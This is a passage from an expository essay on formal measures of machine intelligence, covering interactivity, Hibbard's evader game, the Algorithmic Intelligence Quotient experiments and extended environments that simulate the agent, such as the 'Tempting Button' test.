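- If its outputs are as irregular as coin tosses and unrelated to its past, both terms are about 1,000 bits and again cancel.
- If it replays 1,000 random bits that it received earlier, the first term is about 1,000 bits and the second is only the length of an instruction to copy, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits.

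As the last case shows, a tape recorder can score well. An agent that has found the best action and keeps repeating it scores about zero, although by Legg and Hutter's definition it may be doing everything right. Lewandowski and colleagues claim only that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour, a thesis they call speculative. They also speculate that an agent that sustains a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at that level or below, including behaviour that maximises reward. A tape recorder that keeps recording and replaying new noise is a counterexample to this second idea.

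Their main theorem is that the highest interactivity an automaton can reach lies between αC − c and C + c, where C is its capacity, α is a fraction below 1 and c is a constant. Capacity is limited by the size of the automaton's internal state. For the lower bound, they describe an automaton that uses part of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton and the rest to store its history. It searches possible futures for one that is complex but follows from that history. For the upper bound, they argue that interactivity can't exceed the complexity of the behaviour, and that an automaton can't generate behaviour more complex than its capacity allows.

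The second argument does not account for the inputs, which the automaton does not generate. Suppose an automaton always outputs 0 and receives the same 1,000 random bits over and over from a nearby transmitter. Its past inputs predict its future ones, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits even if it has no memory. An automaton crushed by an anvil would get the same score if we kept recording the inputs that reached its remains. The bound is guaranteed to hold only when the automaton generates all of its inputs.

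Interactivity is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate it from prediction errors. They take the total squared error of a predictor that has stopped learning and subtract that of one that continues to learn. If the first predictor's squared error is 0.5 per step and the second's is 0.1, the estimate over ten steps is 4.

In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and tried to make them hard for the frozen predictor to predict but easy for the learning one. A deep linear policy network learned to produce a slowly changing wave and sustained its interactivity. A standard nonlinear one collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score considerably, even though it could still compute only linear functions. The score therefore depends on how readily a network changes as well as on what it can compute.

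### Could evolution have used such a measure?

Kosoy's verifiability problem starts from the fact that natural selection produced intelligent animals. Nature has limited computing resources, as far as anyone knows, so she argued that a limited process must be able to detect intelligence. The Solomonoff distribution makes this look impossible because it sets no limit on how long a world-program may run. The longest time an *n*-bit program can run before halting grows faster than any computable function of *n*. This growth outpaces the decline in the weight 2^(−n), so the average time needed to simulate a randomly drawn world is infinite.

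She also considered the possibility that the correct measure takes little computation but that programs with high scores are almost impossible to find. Evolution's success would then be luck, and we would observe it only because we are its products.

Natural selection, however, depended on how rivals fared in the world they lived in, so it did not require an average over all worlds. The argument shows that selection did not act on the Legg-Hutter score itself, but selection could have favoured abilities that also raise it. A tester can also estimate the score by drawing worlds at random and discarding any that run for too long. If the discarded worlds have a total weight of *w* and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the score changes by at most *w*. But there is no general method for working out how long to wait before *w* becomes small. Kosoy suggested replacing the Solomonoff distribution with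 the closest one that allows efficient learning, but she wasn't convinced that this was the right definition.

### Hard environments and time to learn

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard made two other criticisms of Legg and Hutter's measure. The first is that hard environments get very little weight, whereas we judge people largely by how they cope with difficult problems. The second is that the measure adds up rewards from the first step, giving the agent no time to learn. People usually get a chance to learn a task before anyone judges them on it.

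His alternative is a guessing game. At each step the environment, called the evader, outputs a bit, and the agent tries to output the same bit at the same moment. The agent passes if, from some step on, it guesses every bit correctly. Its intelligence is the largest *m* for which it passes against every evader with at most *m* internal states, and the number of steps it needs, *t*, separates agents at the same level. An agent can reach any chosen level by listing all the evaders up to that size and always guessing the bit that the first one to fit the record so far would output next.

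The game gives credit for difficulty and allows time to learn, but a single failure can sharply lower a score. An agent that beats almost every evader with 50 states but loses to one with three has an intelligence of at most 2. Exhaustive testing also soon becomes impractical, because an evader with *m* states can follow (2m)^(2m) different rules, which is 10 billion for *m* = 5.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already proposed giving complex environments more weight. Their "anytime" test adapts its difficulty to the examinee. The examiner can stop it at any moment, but the score is more reliable the longer the test runs. Hibbard objected that their measure uses a finite number of environments and therefore can't distinguish between agents above some level.

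### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In 2011 Legg and Veness built a working approximation of the universal measure, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs, ran the agent once in the environment each program defined, and averaged the results. They did not have to calculate any complexities, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it. An earlier test that did calculate them had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

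Their reference machine was a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. In each cycle the program read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, and about 90% stayed within the limit. A random first bit determined whether to reverse the sign of every reward, so an agent that acted at random had an expected score of zero. In the main tests, each memory cell could hold any one of five symbols, and most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. With simple sampling at that size, the average reward per cycle has a standard error of at most 1 point.

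With trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that recorded only the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action after each observation, ranked above these. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first, but it learned more slowly and did not lead in shorter trials. More planning consistently raised its score, while a longer context memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight.

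The long trials partly address Hibbard's complaint about learning time. His complaint about easy environments still applies, since almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but many programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

In the same year, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied an anytime test to Q-learning. In related experiments with worlds of three, six or nine states, people did no better than Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the worlds' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If so, the result reflects the choice of worlds more than the examinees' abilities.

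Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ experiments. The simpler agents' scores matched the original ones well, but MC-AIXI's differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, though Legg and Veness had found none. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but the differences between agents were small, and he thought the environments might not be complex enough. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to agents that use neural networks.

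### Environments that simulate the agent

The AIQ environments respond only to what the agent has done, so they leave out Newcomb's predictor. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) introduces extended environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other circumstances. Its measure keeps Legg and Hutter's formula but sums over computable extended environments whose total reward always lies between −1 and 1. The paper argues that an agent can do well on average only if it takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account, so it interprets the score as a measure of self-reflection.

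Two agents that always act alike in practice can get different scores. For example, an environment might simulate the agent just after it has taken action *b*, and give a reward only if it would take action *a* next. An agent that never takes *b* never faces this situation, but its reward still depends on what it would do there. The agent's code affects the score only through its policy, because the definition requires an environment to treat all programs for the same policy alike. Adding an idle line of code therefore can't change the score, though it can in Orseau and Ring's framework.

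In the "Tempting Button" environment, a button appears on a quarter of turns. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives a reward of −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it wouldn't have. An agent that pushes with probability *p* averages 0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p per turn, so it should never push.

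Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. For each result, the last column lists the constant value of *p* that would give the same average.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Equivalent *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.95 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.97 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 1.00 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.74 |

An agent that tossed a coin would average zero and score higher than all four algorithms. The algorithms learn that whenever they see a button, pushing it is rewarded, but they observe nothing that connects this habit with their losses on the other turns.

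Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification called a "reality check". The modified agent compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If they differ, it repeats its first action forever. They never differ in a history the agent actually produced, so its behaviour in ordinary environments stays the same.

The reality check does matter in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero. The simulated history then contains false rewards, and eventually the recorded actions no longer fit them. The simulated copy then freezes, repeating its first action, so the real agent only has to repeat that action to earn a reward, which is easy to learn. The team combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes, repeating the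 experiment ten times. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms. It also helped both in a version of CartPole that rewarded them for acting as if they learned at half their actual speed.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent checking its own history is a form of self-reflection. But the check helps by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour simple, and the agent needn't learn anything about it. They acknowledge that whether the check raises the overall score depends on the reference machine.

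In both the AIQ test and the extended environments, the agent runs outside the simulated world. The environment may copy the agent but can't damage or rewrite the original, and the agent loses no reward by taking longer to choose. It receives its goal as a reward, so it never has to find a diamond in an unfamiliar physics. It also can't learn about the world from the fact that something built it. In Lewandowski and colleagues' theory, the agent is part of its environment, but their experiment contains no outside world that could harm it.

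A small version of Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example would test at least the effects of damage and limited computation. A tester could place a block of cells with a "heart" on a grid, fill the surrounding cells at random, and count how many steps the heart survives. A five-by-five block has only about 34 million possible starting patterns, so a computer could rank a large share of them. The ranking would still depend on how the tester filled the surrounding cells.
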